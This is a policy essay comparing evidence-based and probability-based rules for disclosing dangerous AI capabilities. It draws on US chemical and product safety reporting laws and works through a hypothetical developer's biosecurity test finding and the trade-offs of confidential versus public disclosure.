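Two American laws from the 1970s require companies to report evidence of danger without first estimating a probability. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA allows 30 days for this report. The Consumer Product Safety Act uses the same phrase for a product with a defect that could create a substantial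 hazard. A company has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, though it can normally spend up to ten working days investigating first.

Neither agency wants companies to wait for proof. The EPA considers both how serious and how likely an effect is, but for the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, it gives little weight to how many people will be exposed. A company can't withhold a finding of tumors in rats merely because it expects few people to touch the chemical. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report signs of a very dangerous capability without first estimating how many people would misuse it.

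Nobody knows what share of reportable findings companies withhold, because outsiders rarely learn of a study that a company didn't report. Some of the best evidence comes from a partial amnesty in 1991, when the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files and handed over old findings. More than 100 companies turned in roughly 10,000 studies. Some of these were probably borderline, since the cap limited what companies would pay for reporting too much. Even so, many companies had probably been reading the law narrowly for years.

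Individual cases confirm that companies sometimes withhold serious findings. In 2005, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement after the EPA said it had failed to report evidence from 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. In 2023, the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for reporting a dangerous treadmill too late. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which the machine had pulled in people, pets or objects, one of which killed a child.

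Basing disclosure on evidence instead of a probability doesn't prevent under-reporting, because companies can still argue about what the evidence "reasonably supports". But it does make violations easier to prove, since an investigator can establish when a company received a study or a complaint much more easily than what probability its managers had in mind.

### One finding under each rule

Birch, a hypothetical developer, is testing a model that it plans to release in three months. In one test, the model corrected several errors in a procedure for growing a pathogen, but it may have memorized the answers during training. Birch's experts think there is a 15% chance that the model could guide a novice through the whole process. They estimate a 2% chance that, within a year of release, someone will use this ability in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

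Since the attack would require the capability, these two estimates imply that the probability of an attack if the capability is real is 2% divided by 15%, or about 13%. The experts may consider this much too high and lower their 2% estimate, or they may accept it and reconsider the release. If they had written only that the capability was "possible" and an attack "unlikely", they might never have noticed this implication.

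Under the accounting tiers, whether Birch would have to disclose depends on which estimate it uses. The 2% chance of an attack is remote, so Birch could say nothing. The 15% chance of the capability is reasonably possible by Deloitte's percentages, which set the upper limit of "remote" at 10%. But the auditors surveyed in 1989 put that limit at 16% on average, so many of them would have called the 15% chance remote too.

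The table shows how the accounting rules and the proposals would apply to Birch's finding. The results for the accounting rules assume that Birch publishes a regular risk report and that the duty covers unreleased models.

| Rule or proposal | Does it apply? | What Birch discloses | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tier, using the 2% chance of an attack | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Reasonably possible tier, using the 15% chance of the capability | Yes, if "remote" ends at 10% | The finding and the possible harm, but no probability | The public, in the next report |
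| Probable tier | Only if the 15% rises to about 70% | That it now treats the model as past its capability threshold | The public, in the next report |
| Accounting rule for guarantees | Yes, however unlikely the harm | The greatest harm the model could cause | The public, in the next report |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 per year | Yes, the estimate is 200 times the limit | The estimate and the reasons for it | The board and a regulator, before release |
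| Limit of 10% per year | No | Nothing | Nobody |
| Confidential early warning | Yes, if the coordinator accepts uncertain findings | The test and its results in full | A government coordinator, soon after the test |
| Public risk statement | Only if its scope includes possible future harm | A general description | The public, on the next publication date |
| Duty based on evidence, as for chemicals and products | Arguably | The result and what Birch knows about it | An agency, within 24 hours to 30 days |

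The evidence-based duty is uncertain because Birch's lawyers could argue that a test result doesn't "reasonably support" anything if the experts think it is probably misleading. A regulator could reply that Birch should report first and investigate afterward. Lawmakers could settle the question by listing the test results that trigger the duty, such as a model outperforming specialists at correcting a dangerous procedure.

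If a more realistic trial raised the chance of the capability from 15% to 60% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the chance of an attack would rise to 8%, which is still remote by Deloitte's percentages. Even if Birch became certain of the capability, the chance of an attack would reach only 13%. A threshold based on the probability of harm could therefore let Birch stay silent until it was almost sure that its model could help kill thousands of people, while a threshold based on the capability would require disclosure much sooner.

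A threshold that falls as the harm grows would help, but this case also shows how sensitive the result is to errors in the probability estimate. Under the earlier assumptions about the cost and benefit of disclosure, the threshold for a $10 billion harm was 2%. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the attack would cause that much harm, so Birch's estimate is exactly at the threshold. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, and the calculation can't determine whether the risk should be disclosed.

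Birch could also avoid this limit by lowering its estimate from 2% to 1.9%. To get below the limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have to lower the estimate by a factor of 200, which would be much harder to justify to anyone who had read the experts' notes.

### What publishing would give an attacker

Telling the public about Birch's finding could help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that publishing too early can alert attackers to a capability, and their system gives defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public. They also note that researchers are more likely to publish too early if they have no trusted place to report. A confidential channel can therefore make dangerous publication less likely, even if its main purpose is to inform the government.

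How much an announcement helps an attacker depends on what is in it. If Birch wrote only that an unreleased model might be able to help with biological weapons, an attacker would learn little and couldn't use the model. The news might encourage someone to steal the model, which is a good reason to let Birch improve its security before announcing anything. Publishing the procedure, the errors the model corrected or the questions that got past its filters would be far more dangerous, because these details could help an attacker even if Birch never released the model.

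Confidential reporting has its own risks. Officials may ignore a report without anyone outside knowing. Laboratories and hospitals can't prepare for a danger unless the coordinator tells them about it. Customers and voters also can't use a confidential report to decide how far to trust the developer.

Birch could reduce both dangers by sending the full results to the government immediately and publishing a short notice a few weeks later. In the notice, Birch would name the kind of danger, give the 15% estimate and its range, and say that it was withholding details. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That deadline works because the company can usually fix the software, and the details then do much less harm. A procedure for growing a pathogen can't be made harmless this way, so its details should stay secret even after the public learns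 of the finding.
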